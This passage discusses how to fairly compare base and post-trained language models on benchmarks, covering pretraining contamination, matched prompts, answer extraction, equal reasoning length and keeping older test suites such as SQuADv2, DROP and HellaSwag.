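Comparing a model with its base version is a less certain way to measure the effects of post-training than it was in 2022. Developers of Qwen and some Olmo models have included instruction data in pretraining, and Google and Meta chose the pretraining mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by how well trial models did on benchmarks. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) says that recent base models may also have trained on other models' output, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a cleaner example. A modern base model may therefore already have some of the benefits of post-training, and perhaps some of the costs. To interpret the comparison, outsiders would need the developer to disclose what went into the pretraining data.

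Researchers should give both models the same prompt, with the same solved examples. But some reasoning models do worse when given examples, so researchers should also test each model with the prompt that suits it best. A loss that appears under only one of these conditions probably comes from format. Harmon and colleagues used the best prompt for each model, and also set the software to stop at a specified point so that base models couldn't continue into another question.

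Answer extraction needs as much care. A fair scorer would accept "25 to 44" inside a full sentence, but not in a reply that listed every age group. For multiple-choice tests such as HellaSwag, researchers could report scores both from comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each answer and from asking it for a letter.

At least one version of the test should also keep reasoning length equal. Harmon and colleagues allowed most models up to 32,768 tokens, but an equal limit doesn't produce answers of equal length, because a base model may stop after a few words while a reasoning model writes thousands. Testing both models with short answers and again with long ones would show whether extra reasoning makes up for a lost skill.

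Finally, researchers should choose the test suite before seeing any scores and keep the old tests in it. SQuADv2, DROP, HellaSwag and the translation test together have about 33,000 questions in the versions OpenAI used. A laboratory that has kept its base, SFT and preference-trained checkpoints could run these tests on all three for a tiny fraction of the cost of training the model.
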